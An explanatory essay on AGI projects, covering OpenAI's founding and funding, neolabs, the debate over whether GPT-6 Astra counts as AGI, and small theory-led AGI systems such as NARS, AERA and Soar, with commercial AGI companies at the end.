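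OpenAI began in 2015, after Greg Brockman decided to leave the payments company Stripe, where he was chief technology officer. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he recalls being struck by a 1950 paper in which Alan Turing suggested building a "child machine" and teaching it with rewards and punishments, since nobody could write down all the rules for intelligent conversation. When Brockman asked his professors at Harvard about AI research, they showed him language programs with hand-coded rules, and he concluded that these would never lead to AGI. The success of deep learning changed his mind about the field. Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison sent him to the investor Sam Altman, hoping that Altman would persuade him to stay. Within minutes, Brockman and Altman found that they both wanted to start something in AI.

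OpenAI's co-founders included Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever, one of the creators of AlexNet. Sam Altman proposed a nonprofit, and its backers pledged $1 billion, although only about $130 million in donations arrived. The backers had reasons to give other than a share of future profits. Musk, for example, was afraid that Google would control the technology.

Brockman said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that OpenAI "did everything in reverse", because it pursued a technology without knowing how anyone would use it. Its researchers trained a program to play the video game Dota, saw that it kept improving as they added computing power, and looked for other problems where more computing power would also help. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders thought they would need billions of dollars a year, which donors were not going to provide. In 2019 they set up a company that could offer investors a limited profit,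 and Microsoft invested $1 billion.

Even this was small by later standards. OpenAI and Anthropic together raised $5.3 billion in the seven years between OpenAI's founding and the release of ChatGPT, according to Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in many AI companies. By the end of June 2026, OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion, a combined total almost 60 times as large (PitchBook, 2026).

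### Why a general model can pay for itself

A customer with one task has little reason to build a general system, but a company that sells to millions of customers can divide the cost among all of them. Suppose a company spends $600 million on training a general model, and each answer then costs 1 cent of computing power. Its rivals build a separate program for each task. Each program costs $2 million, but it is smaller and needs only 0.1 cents of computing power per answer. Customers want 50 million answers for each task. In millions of dollars, the costs for n tasks are

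general model: 600 + 0.5n

specialised programs: 2n + 0.05n = 2.05n

The specialised programs and the general model cost the same at about 387 tasks. For 100 tasks, the specialised programs cost $205 million and the general model costs $650 million. For 1,000 tasks, the programs cost $2.05 billion and the general model costs $1.1 billion.

Once the company has paid for the training, the general model is especially cheap for rare tasks. If beekeepers want a total of 10,000 answers about their taxes, the model can supply them for $100, while a specialized program would cost $2 million, or $200 an answer. For very common tasks, a specialized program can be cheaper. It saves 0.9 cents on each answer, so it recovers its $2 million cost after about 222 million answers.

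The calculation assumes that the general model does every task well enough to sell, which was rarely true before large language models. These companies need so much capital because they have to spend the $600 million before they can sell any answers. That figure is realistic, since Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) put the cost of training a frontier-sized model at hundreds of millions of dollars and said it could soon approach $1 billion. A company may also have to spend that much again soon if a competitor releases a better model.

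### How broad training produced many abilities

During training, a language model predicts the next word or part of a word in a passage. The training program compares the prediction with the actual text and slightly adjusts the numbers in the network to make the correct continuation more likely. The program repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

If the passage is a French sentence followed by half of its English translation, knowing something about both languages helps predict the rest. If the passage is a worked sum, being able to add helps. A network that gets better at predicting text on every subject therefore picks up many abilities from a single training goal. Companies then train the model further on examples of following instructions and on problems whose answers they can check.

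None of this required a theory of how memory, reasoning and planning fit together in a mind. According to Radical Ventures, Sutskever expected large networks with enough data to develop abilities that smaller, more carefully designed systems would not have. The people who designed cognitive architectures had expected almost the opposite.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its results show how far this approach has come. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) collects many of them:

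- Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.
- It scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can use ordinary computer programs.
- It scored 57.2 percent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, which has expert-level questions from many disciplines.

Around the same time, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The company used Astra to formalise and verify the proof. The AGI Society points out that a more capable internal model had produced the proof, so it is not evidence of what Astra could do by itself.

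Computer use was part of OpenAI's original plan. Brockman told Stratechery that in November 2015 the founders imagined a single AI that could help with any task people do on a computer by seeing the pixels on the screen and operating the keyboard and mouse.

### The neolabs

Neolabs are recent, investor-funded AI research companies, usually founded by well-known researchers and often without a product. Radical Ventures counts more than 40 and says they have raised over $40 billion. Leonis Capital, another venture firm, counts 119 and puts the money invested since 2024 at $94.3 billion, in a report that appeared in Chinese in 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Leonis includes companies working on robotics and on AI for science. Most of the 119 have no revenue.

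Both firms invest in start-ups, so neither is disinterested. By spring 2026, venture capital firms had put $18.8 billion into AI start-ups founded since the beginning of 2025, according to figures that Benzinga attributes to CNBC and Claw Times (2026) traces to the data company Dealroom. This provides only a rough check, because it covers AI start-ups of every kind but leaves out older neolabs and later investments. Tens of billions of dollars is therefore a believable total for the neolabs, but the exact number depends heavily on which companies are counted.

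Many neolabs have very few staff for the money they raise. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes one that raised $1 billion in nine months at a valuation of $6 billion. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which had hired 43 people, according to a Financial Times report listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. That is about $28 million per employee. By staff numbers alone, both companies would have fallen somewhere in the middle of the 2020 survey's size categories. Radical Ventures says that well over half of a neolab's spending usually goes to computing power rather than salaries.

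Leonis Capital has a plausible explanation for why investors accept this. Venture firms used to prefer software companies to long scientific projects because software companies could show results in months. An AI laboratory that makes a breakthrough can also reach paying customers within months, as OpenAI and Anthropic have shown. But before the breakthrough, investors have little evidence to judge it by. A biotechnology company has to pass a fixed series of clinical trials. A neolab has no equivalent, so investors look at who founded it, who has joined it and who else is investing. Thinking Machines, whose co-founder Mira Murati had been OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion before it released any product.

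DeepMind has supplied more neolab founders than any other company, but some reports exaggerate how many employees have left to start companies. Chandler (2026), in *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*, writes that 112 former employees had launched start-ups in about a year. But Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months* (2026) found 38 who had started a company and 74 who described their new role as "stealth", which may not mean a start-up. These two groups add up to 112, so both articles probably use the same data.

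Most neolabs that aim at general intelligence think today's language models lack something important. Radical Ventures groups them by what they want to add or change:

| Approach | What its supporters want | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| World models | Models that learn from video and sensors to predict how an environment will change | World Labs, AMI |
| Reinforcement learning | Agents that discover new things by trial and error, often in simulations | Ineffable Intelligence, Reflection |
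| Continual learning | Models that keep learning after training without losing what they knew | Core Automation, Adaption Labs |
| Recursive self-improvement | Models that propose and make improvements to their own design | Recursive Superintelligence, Inherent |
| Energy-based models | Models that score whole solutions against a set of constraints | Logical Intelligence, Flapping Airplanes |
| Diffusion | Models that write and refine whole blocks of text at once, which is faster | Inception Labs |

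New AGI projects keep appearing. In October 2026 Thore Graepel, a co-creator of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, launched Metis Reasoning in London. Constantin (2026) reports in *Metis Reasoning* that one of the founders complained that the arguments current models produce "basically can't be trusted".

Not every neolab is an AGI project. By Radical Ventures' figures, neolabs pursuing general intelligence have raised $15 billion of the $40 billion total. NEA, a venture capital firm that expects neolabs to do well, says large companies buying AI start-ups want specific capabilities, not general intelligence.

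### Ineffable Intelligence

Ineffable Intelligence, a London company whose stated mission is to create superintelligence, clearly has a general aim. Kahn's account shows how quickly such a company can now get started. Heather Gorham, a partner at the Seattle venture firm Flying Fish, approached the DeepMind researcher David Silver in early 2024, in case he ever decided to leave. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and a friend of Silver's, set up the company in November 2025, and Silver became a director in January 2026. In April it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest ever first round of venture funding, and several hundred times what Thiel's fund had put into DeepMind. Silver had been a director for only about three months, so the investors were paying mainly for his record and his plan.

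The plan is to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning, the method Silver is best known for. A program tries an action, receives a reward if it works, and becomes more likely to do something similar again. Silver's supporters argue that a language model mostly recombines what people have written, while a program that learns from the results of its own actions can find things nobody knows. Reinforcement learning works very well in Go, where the rules determine who has won. It is much harder to define the reward for a good legal argument or a useful scientific question, and a company that wants general intelligence will face many such tasks.

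In September Ineffable added six "cofounders", although none of them founded it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*. Four came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a program that beat leading players of the video game StarCraft II. Gorham also joined, to work on fundraising, operations and computing power. She had helped arrange a computing partnership with Google Cloud, so Ineffable depends partly on the company that owns DeepMind.

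### The reply that these projects are AGI projects only in name

Voss and Jovanović would not take the number of neolabs as evidence that AGI projects are common. In 2023 they wrote that several large efforts had "nominally" been working on AGI, "most notably DeepMind". They borrow a scheme from DARPA that divides AI into three waves. The first used handwritten rules. The second uses neural networks and reinforcement learning, and would include Ineffable's method as well as OpenAI's. They expect AGI to come from a third wave, in which systems learn continuously, form their own concepts and monitor their own thinking. They regard cognitive architectures as the obvious candidate, and Voss's company is developing one.

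The complaint that these companies have no plan is not very convincing. According to The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026), OpenAI's founders agreed on three technical steps at a retreat in Napa, California, and have followed them ever since. Ineffable also has a definite plan, which is to learn by trial and error, and Voss and Jovanović themselves list that among the ways an AGI should learn. Their real objection is that the plans rest on the wrong theory.

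They have a better argument about distraction. OpenAI serves about a billion people, and much of its daily work is on products, so it is hard to call it a pure AGI project. But it has also dropped products that did not fit its research. Brockman told Stratechery that OpenAI had cancelled its video generator, Sora, to focus on building "one AGI, one system, one unified stack". A company that had fallen completely into the narrow AI trap probably wouldn't have done that, although agents that do office work may also be more profitable than videos.

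### What has happened to the 2023 objections

Voss and Jovanović gave specific reasons for doubting that language models would grow into AGI, which makes it possible to check them.

They wrote that language models "fundamentally lack robust reasoning". Given the results in mathematics, this no longer holds as a general statement. They also expected such models to have trouble adapting. But ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions.

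Their objection that language models do not keep learning as they work has held up better, and some neolabs exist because their founders consider this a serious flaw. But companies have worked around part of the problem by letting models write notes and read them later. If a customer asks for all measurements in metric units, a model can write this down and follow it next month. Brockman said that this simple method had worked far better than anyone could reasonably have expected, and that he did not care whether a system stored its memories in notes or in the network itself. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but probably less well for skills that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

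Reliability also remains a problem. Astra's score of 72.6 percent on OSWorld means that it failed more than a quarter of the tasks. If a job consisted of ten such tasks in a row, and nobody corrected the mistakes, Astra would complete the job only about 4 percent of the time (0.726 to the tenth power).

Voss and Jovanović's least accurate suggestion was that hardware might no longer be a major bottleneck. Radical Ventures says guaranteed access to computing power now constrains neolabs more than money does.

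Brockman draws the opposite conclusion. He said in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the debate about how far text models can go is over: "it is going to go to AGI". The evidence for that is not conclusive either, partly because the newest systems differ from the 2023 models in more than size. In a post quoted by gleem in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of relying on neural networks alone, called Astra's use of explicit symbolic models "extraordinarily vindicating". Voss and Jovanović had also expected AGI to combine pattern matching with symbolic reasoning. If Marcus is right about how Astra works, language models may be getting closer to AGI partly by acquiring features that their critics said they needed.

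### The announcements of September 2026

According to Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Brockman told reporters when OpenAI launched Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", though he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". He went further in his interview with Stratechery, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips. He also promised 400,000 more. *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns on the same day. It was Huang's second such announcement of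 the year; he based the first on the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw (TechSpot, 2026).

Both men had a financial interest in the claim. Nvidia sells AI chips and has invested in more AI model companies than any venture firm, by Radical Ventures' count. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Altman has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", but the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age that OpenAI needs to "achieve" it to keep raising money.

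In its assessment, published on 10 September, the AGI Society notes that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Since researchers have not agreed on a test of AGI, the society compares Astra's results with many proposed tests, which include holding a conversation, learning to play games, earning a degree, doing paid jobs and making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage have proposed ten very different tasks and would regard success at eight as strong evidence of generality.

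The society finds evidence that Astra has several of the abilities that researchers associate with general intelligence, but nobody had directly tested it on others. This is a fair way to treat the claim, and it shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of test. In 1970 Minsky predicted a machine that could read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, according to Scientific American. A language model can read Shakespeare and tell jokes, but it would need a capable robot body to grease a car.

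Some definitions require much less breadth. *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the research firm Forrester, says that AGI is already here. At Forrester's lowest stage, a system must carry out related tasks over several days, identify gaps in its own knowledge, and improve its actions using memory and self-criticism. It needs to do this only within a specific domain and under close supervision. Many people would consider an AI limited to one domain to be narrow.

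### Whether AGI projects are still few

If an AGI project is any group that says it is building AGI and has work to show, such projects are now common among the companies that train the most capable models. They include OpenAI, Google DeepMind and, according to Science News, the Chinese company DeepSeek, as well as a good number of neolabs. They also have most of the money. Radical Ventures puts the total funding of the frontier labs at nearly $400 billion. But AGI projects are still a small minority of AI organisations. Even if all 119 companies on Leonis Capital's list were trying to build AGI, thousands of others would still be selling programs that detect fraud, read scans or recommend films.

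AGI projects remain rare under Voss and Jovanović's stricter definition, because most of the new money has gone to methods they think cannot work. Their count might include some cognitive architectures and perhaps a few small groups such as Keen Technologies, Oak Lab and Ndea, which depend on founders, donors or volunteers. But this count will look less reasonable if language models keep acquiring the abilities Voss and Jovanović said were missing.

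Few projects, if any, count as AGI projects when judged by what their systems can do, whether or not Astra is AGI. If it is not, there may be no successful AGI project yet, and if it is, only the few companies that can afford to train a comparable model have one.

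## How small AGI groups do research differently from mainstream machine learning

According to Wang, an AGI project typically has three parts: a theory of intelligence in ordinary language, a model that expresses the theory in symbols or mathematics, and a computer program that implements the model. In his own project, NARS, the theory is that intelligence means adapting with too little knowledge and too few resources. The model is a logic for reasoning under those conditions, and several programs implement it.

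Mainstream machine learning research usually starts with a dataset and doesn't require a theory of intelligence. For example, a researcher who wants to improve image recognition can train a redesigned network on more than a million photographs from ImageNet, then test it on others she held back. If it scores better than earlier networks, she publishes a paper, and other researchers try to beat her score.

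| | Mainstream machine learning | Small AGI groups |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers fix first | A dataset and a scoring rule | A theory of intelligence |
| What counts as progress | A better score than earlier methods | A system that does more of what the theory requires |
| Data and computing power | Often millions of examples and many chips | Usually modest amounts of both |
| Where results appear | Large machine-learning conferences | AGI conferences, the AGI Society's journal, books and technical reports |
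| What lasts longest | Datasets and shared software tools | The theory and design, sometimes for decades |

These differences are only tendencies. Wang and Goertzel point out that some AGI researchers concentrate on building systems and leave theory for later, and many machine-learning researchers prove theorems.

Researchers who start with a dataset can usually tell quickly when an idea is bad. Someone training an image network, for example, may know within days that a change made it worse. A theory of intelligence takes much longer to test, because someone has to formalise and program a good part of it first. Wang and Goertzel warn that any mistake in the theory will eventually show up in the project, and that technical fixes can rarely correct it. A group could work on a program for ten years before finding out that the theory behind it was wrong.

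A theory helps a group decide what to build when there is no score to improve. For example, if a system's knowledge is always incomplete, it must be able to change its beliefs, so it needs a record of how much evidence each belief has. Wang derived much of NARS's design this way.

### Three design strategies

A group that wants to build a whole mind has to decide how many techniques to use and when to combine them. Wang distinguishes three strategies, which can be illustrated with a machine that runs a small shop:

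- **Hybrid:** Separate teams build a speech recogniser, a program that orders stock and a memory for customers, using whatever methods suit each job. Engineers then connect the finished parts.
- **Integrated:** One team first designs the whole machine, including how speech, planning and memory will exchange information. It then builds each part to fit the design, and the parts can use different techniques.
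- **Unified:** The team chooses one core technique, such as logical reasoning, and keeps extending it. Understanding a request, remembering a customer and deciding what to order all become kinds of reasoning.

In Emerj's *Putting the Horse Before the Cart May Lead the Way*, Wang informally estimates that separately built parts fail to work together 9.99 times out of 10, though he grants that nobody has proved the hybrid strategy impossible. In the integrated strategy, the parts are hard to coordinate. Thórisson and Helgason (2012) wrote that no system had yet integrated a broad range of abilities, partly because combining so many functions is inherently complex. The core technique of the unified strategy may not extend to everything a mind does.

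Wang classifies six of the 13 projects on his list as integrated, seven as unified and none as hybrid. This is partly because he lists only projects clearly aimed at AGI, and he associates the hybrid strategy with mainstream researchers. The unified group includes NARS but also ChatGPT, which came from mainstream machine learning and is the most successful example of extending a single technique.

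### Newell's argument

To argue for designing the whole system first, Wang cites an essay by Allen Newell, co-creator of the General Problem Solver. *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win* (Newell, 1972) comments on a set of papers in experimental psychology. Newell thought the papers were excellent but doubted that another thirty years of similar ones would add up to a theory of the mind.

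Newell listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they were trying to answer, such as whether the mind processes things one at a time or several at once. Psychologists were treating science as a game of 20 questions, in which each experiment settles one point, but the points never stayed settled. For example, when people hear a different series of sounds in each ear, they find it easier to report one ear's series and then the other's than to report the sounds in pairs. Psychologists had written hundreds of papers related to this effect over 18 years, and a new one had just proposed another explanation.

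He blamed this partly on people's ability to do the same task in different ways. Suppose an experimenter times how long volunteers take to say how many dots are in a small group. One volunteer counts, another recognises the pattern, and a third has noticed that there are never more than five dots and stops counting early. The average of their times doesn't describe how any of them did the task. Unless a theory specifies the order of the mental steps and the conditions for each, someone can always explain the same times with a different method.

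Newell suggested three remedies. Psychologists could write complete programs that perform the experimental tasks, study one complicated task such as chess in full, or build a single program that does many tasks, perhaps including a standard intelligence test.

This supports studying the mind as a whole, but Newell did not make the same complaint about AI. He thought AI had "the ingredients of accumulation", because researchers kept producing programs that did everything earlier programs did and more. Engineers can also read the programs they write, whereas psychologists have to guess a person's method from behavior. Using his essay against narrow AI therefore requires a further argument, such as Wang's claim that the finished parts will not fit together.

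### How NARS handles evidence

The Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) has no axioms, or permanently accepted statements, about the world. It must accept new information at any time, even information that contradicts what it received earlier. It also has limited memory and time, so it cannot examine all its stored information before answering. Under these conditions, nobody can guarantee that its conclusions are true. *Evidence and Uncertainty*, a set of Temple University lecture notes on NARS, calls a conclusion reasonable if the available evidence supports it.

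Take the statement "ravens are black". A black raven is positive evidence, a raven of another colour is negative evidence, and anything else is irrelevant. If w+ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the total amount, NARS gives the statement two numbers, a frequency f and a confidence c:

f = w+ / w

c = w / (w + k)

The frequency is the share of the evidence that is positive. The confidence compares the evidence so far with a fixed amount of future evidence, k. Confidence rises towards 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches 1. The table uses k = 2, the value in an early version of NARS.

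| Ravens observed | w+ | w | f | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 black | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 8 black | 8 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 8 black, 2 white | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 80 black, 20 white | 80 | 100 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

The last two rows have the same frequency, but new evidence changes it more in the smaller sample. If the next ten ravens are all white, the frequency falls from 0.80 to 0.40 in the smaller sample and only to 0.73 in the larger one.

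The same information can be written as a range. After k more observations, the frequency must lie between w+ / (w + k), if they are all negative, and (w+ + k) / (w + k), if they are all positive. The range is 0.67 to 0.83 for 8 black ravens out of 10, and 0.78 to 0.80 for 80 out of 100. Its width is always 1 − c.

Wang points out that high confidence does not mean the frequency is close to the truth. If all 100 ravens came from one valley with unusual birds, the confidence would still be 0.98.

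NARS can also obtain evidence by reasoning. In *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, a paper from 1993, Wang tells the system that about 90 percent of doves fly (f = 0.9, c = 0.9) and that doves are birds (f = 1, c = 0.9). NARS uses doves as evidence about birds in general. It calculates the amount of evidence by multiplying the second statement's frequency by both confidences:

w = 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

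The evidence amounts to only 0.81 of an observation, so the conclusion that birds fly has a frequency of 0.9 but a confidence of just 0.81 / 2.81, or 0.29. When Wang adds the same facts about swans, the total evidence doubles to 1.62 and the confidence rises to 0.45, while the frequency stays at 0.9.

Finally, he tells NARS that penguins are birds and do not fly. This adds 0.81 to the total evidence and nothing to the positive evidence, which stays at 0.9 × 1.62, or about 1.46. The frequency falls to 1.46 / 2.43 = 0.6. The confidence rises to 2.43 / 4.43 = 0.55 because NARS has more evidence, even though that evidence conflicts. The result would be the same if NARS had been told about the penguins first. NARS also has to track where each conclusion came from to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

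Wang (2011) argues that a belief needs at least two numbers to remain open to revision, because a single probability does not show how much evidence it is based on. A probability of 0.5 might mean that a system knows almost nothing or that it has a lot of evenly balanced evidence, and a new observation should matter much more in the first case. This is a good argument for storing the amount of evidence, but not for choosing the formulas in NARS over alternatives. A statistician could, for instance, keep a probability distribution over the possible frequencies. Wang's earlier paper mentions approaches of this kind but does not compare them with his own.

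Evidence about ravens and doves requires only the simplest part of the logic. *DriftScript* (2026), a paper on a programming language for one of the newer NARS programs, explains that the full logic has nine levels. Later levels add if-then statements, time, actions and goals, and the last adds self-monitoring.

Wang has worked on this design for more than thirty years. *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a 1995 dissertation on version 3.0, a 2006 book on version 4.3, a 2016 paper with Patrick Hammer and Tony Lofthouse on an open-source version, and a 2025 second edition of his book on the logic. *Anti-Goal Reasoning* (2026) proposes another extension to resolve a paradox in how the logic handles goals. The programs have changed more than the theory, which has kept the same basic assumption.

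### AERA

Kristinn Thórisson leads AERA, an AGI project at Reykjavik University and the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines. The project adopts Wang's definition of intelligence, but the system's knowledge consists mainly of small cause-and-effect models. Programmers supply a "seed" of initial code and knowledge, and the system is supposed to add the rest from experience.

*The Construction of Reality in an AI* (2023) explains that each model in AERA has a left-hand pattern, a right-hand pattern and equations called guards. A simple model might link the command "move the hand by 10 centimetres" to the hand's new position, with an equation that adds 10 to the old position. AERA can use the model forwards to predict what a command will do, or backwards to find a command that achieves a goal. When a prediction fails or AERA achieves a goal unexpectedly, it makes new models of what happened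 and tries them out. It removes models that perform badly.

Before working on AERA, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are extremely hard to find. AERA instead makes many small changes and keeps the ones that work. It cannot rewrite the part of itself that manages its basic motivations.

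The European Union paid for AERA's main demonstration through a project called HUMANOBS, which ran from December 2008 to June 2012, according to *HUMANOBS*, a page from ISTC-CNR, an Italian partner. CORDIS, the EU's research database, lists grants to six organisations that total €2,025,000. According to the CORDIS description, the applicants promised a virtual television host that could present a 10-minute programme and had the social skills of an average human host.

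*Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues, 2013) describes a system, S1, that observed two people who met as animated figures in a virtual room. In the first experiment, one person asked the other to move coloured blocks. S1 started with a seed that contained commands such as "grab" and "release", categories such as colour, and a few goals. One goal was to please the interviewer, which meant getting a "thank you" or a new question.

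After about two and a half minutes, S1 could take over either role without errors. It had learned to move a block by grabbing it and then moving its hand. It had also learned to point when it said "there" and to work out which block the word "it" referred to.

The second experiment was an interview about recycling, with a vocabulary of 100 words and no grammar in the seed. This time S1 needed about 20 hours of observation, and Nivel and colleagues again found no errors. In one test, the person S1 was interviewing deliberately gave unusually long answers. S1 had never encountered this, but it predicted that the interview would run over its time limit, so it interrupted.

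S1 learned a lot from a small seed, and its error-free interview about recycling was a real achievement, though far from what a television host does. The tests were also quite easy. S1 observed two of its developers and then talked to one of them. The team looked for errors by watching videos, and also compared the timing of S1's behaviour with that of the humans. Nivel and colleagues expected the skills to work with a wider range of people, but a conversation with a stranger would have been a much better test. S1 also did not use AERA's ability to model and manage its own operation, an important part of the plan for self-improvement.

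The project continued with other funding. In 2020 Cisco Systems gave the Icelandic institute a two-year grant to develop a prototype, as Computer Weekly's *Icelandic research could revolutionise AI* reports. Wang still listed AERA as active in February 2026.

### Soar

Newell followed his third remedy, building one program for many tasks, when he developed Soar with John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom at Carnegie Mellon in the early 1980s. He worked on it until he died in 1992, according to Mind Hacks' *You can’t play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015). Laird continued the project at the University of Michigan.

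Soar stores skills as if-then rules. At each step, it uses the rules that fit the situation to choose what to do next. If those rules aren't enough to make the choice, Soar automatically creates a subgoal. Suppose a robot running Soar is looking for the kitchen and has no rule for choosing between two doors. Soar creates a subgoal of choosing a door and works through where each one leads. When it finds that the left door leads to the kitchen, it stores the result as a new rule, so it can choose immediately next time. Its developers call this learning "chunking".

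For many years, Soar's developers tried to use as few mechanisms as possible, and the system learned only through chunking. They later added learning from rewards and separate memories for past events and facts, because they wanted Soar to capture all the knowledge available to it without disrupting its work. A theory-led project can evidently change a basic principle, though it may take a long time.

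Soar's best-known demonstration was a US military exercise in 1997, in which Soar programs flew simulated aircraft on hundreds of missions. Programmers had written thousands of rules for these programs by hand, so the exercise showed that Soar could support a large, complicated skill, but not that it could learn one. Military research agencies have provided much of the project's money, and Fitzgerald and colleagues found such funding to be common among academic AGI projects.

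### Dependence on one leader

Soar outlived Newell, probably in part because Laird and Rosenbloom had worked on it from the beginning. Many projects have no one to take over. According to the 2020 survey, DeSTIN and SNePS ended when their leaders left or retired. Wang no longer lists OSCAR, a reasoning system by the philosopher John Pollock, because it is inactive. He does not say why it became inactive, but Pollock died in 2009.

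These groups are vulnerable because their specialized work limits students' job prospects and makes leaders hard to replace. A student who has spent five years on an unusual cognitive architecture may find that nobody else is hiring people to work on it, whereas one trained in an image-recognition laboratory can use the same datasets and software at hundreds of others. A new leader would have to learn why the old one made each decision, and an ambitious researcher might prefer to start with a theory of her own.

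A precise written model reduces this risk. Wang has published the logic of NARS in detail, so other people can write their own programs for it, such as the recent DriftNARS. Most AGI projects active in 2017 were also still active in 2020, though the survey used a loose standard for "active".

### Testing and reproducing the results

NARS draws conclusions from statements, S1 conducted interviews and Soar flew simulated aircraft. These results do not show which system is closest to general intelligence, because the three groups attempted different tasks. Someone choosing between the systems has to judge them mostly by how plausible the theories behind them seem.

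Outsiders also have trouble checking the results. About half of the projects in the 2020 survey did not publish their code. AERA's code is public, but repeating the interviews would also require the virtual room, motion tracking and speech recognition. According to OpenAERA's *Publications*, most of the papers it lists come from the two Icelandic institutions behind the project, so independent tests are probably rare.

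Some AGI researchers have begun to make benchmarks. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) presents 1,000 reasoning problems in English, each translated into the formal language of NARS. In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and the task is to decide whether the statement "Jasiah is not innovative" is true. The correct answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the problem connects these facts to being innovative.

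Gabriel and Wang ran every translation through a version of NARS and kept a problem only if the program gave the expected answer, so that version gets all 1,000 right by design. The benchmark is therefore useful for testing whether a language model can translate English into a form that NARS can use, but not for measuring how well NARS reasons. The number of problems they discarded would be more informative about that. They also converted the program's results into "true", "false" or "uncertain" using only the frequency, so the benchmark does not test the confidence values that Wang considers essential.

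AGI researchers reply that the usual benchmarks were made for narrow systems, and have proposed several alternatives. Wang suggests judging a theory by whether it agrees with what is known about human intelligence, gives concrete guidance for building a machine, and is compact. In the same book, Selmer Bringsjord and John Licato propose giving AGI systems intelligence tests designed for people, much as Newell had suggested. Sam Adams and Steve Burbeck prefer a progression of abilities that starts with simpler kinds of intelligence, such as an octopus's.

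In *Requirements for General Intelligence*, Bieger and Thórisson want researchers to list the minimum requirements for a general system and use them to judge whether a design could ever become one, with air traffic control as an example. The designers of AERA had already written such a list, which includes learning continuously, controlling attention and operating for long periods without help from programmers. Such a list can expose, for instance, a design that has no way to learn after its release. But the same people often write both the requirements and the design, and a system can have a component for every requirement and still perform badly.

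Thórisson has also said that a valid test of AGI would measure whether a system can learn by itself, innovate, pursue new objectives, and explain and predict what happens. His institute says AERA can do these things. An outsider could check this by choosing a task after the programmers had finished. For example, AERA might watch two strangers do an unfamiliar job and then take the place of one of them, while other people judge the result. Competing systems could attempt the same job after the same amount of observation, which would give the groups a common test even if their theories differ.

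## AGI companies that lived by selling narrower products

Universities and public grants have supported NARS, AERA and Soar. Companies have to find money elsewhere, and several AGI companies have done so by selling something much narrower than AGI. This work can help the research by covering salaries and producing components that a general system would need anyway, but it can also take researchers' time away from building that system.

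| | Founded | Staff | Main sources of money | What it sold | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss's companies | 2001 | 12 in the current team | Over $100 million in sales | Automated customer service | Returned to AGI research in late 2024 |
| Webmind | 1997 | 130 at most | Private investors and venture capital | Market prediction, document sorting | Closed in April 2001 |
| Novamente | 2001 | Over 20 in 2008 | Contracts | Consulting, virtual pets | Parts of its software became OpenCog |
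| Cycorp | 1984 as a project, 1994 as a company | 54 in 2005 | A research consortium, then contracts | Database and search tools | Survived for decades without reaching AGI |
| Vicarious | 2010 | About 30 to 50 in 2020 | $250 million from investors | Industrial robotics | Alphabet bought it in 2022 |

### Peter Voss's companies

Voss started his first AI company, Adaptive AI, in 2001. It spent about five years building what *Commercial AGI is a Catch 22*, Emerj's interview with Voss, calls an intelligence engine. In 2008 he launched Smart Action to sell the technology, according to a profile by the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks. Smart Action automated companies' telephone lines, and Voss's sales pitch was that callers who hated talking to a computer would "hate it less".

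He soon found that customers gave him little reason to make the engine more general. He told Emerj that it is "always quicker and cheaper to get good results" by putting in human knowledge by hand.

Voss's solution was to do the research in a separate company, AGI Innovations, and pay for it with the telephone business. He started AGI Innovations in 2013, the year he stopped running Smart Action. The new company's staff continued work on Adaptive AI's engine and built a prototype personal assistant called Aigo, which became a company in 2017.

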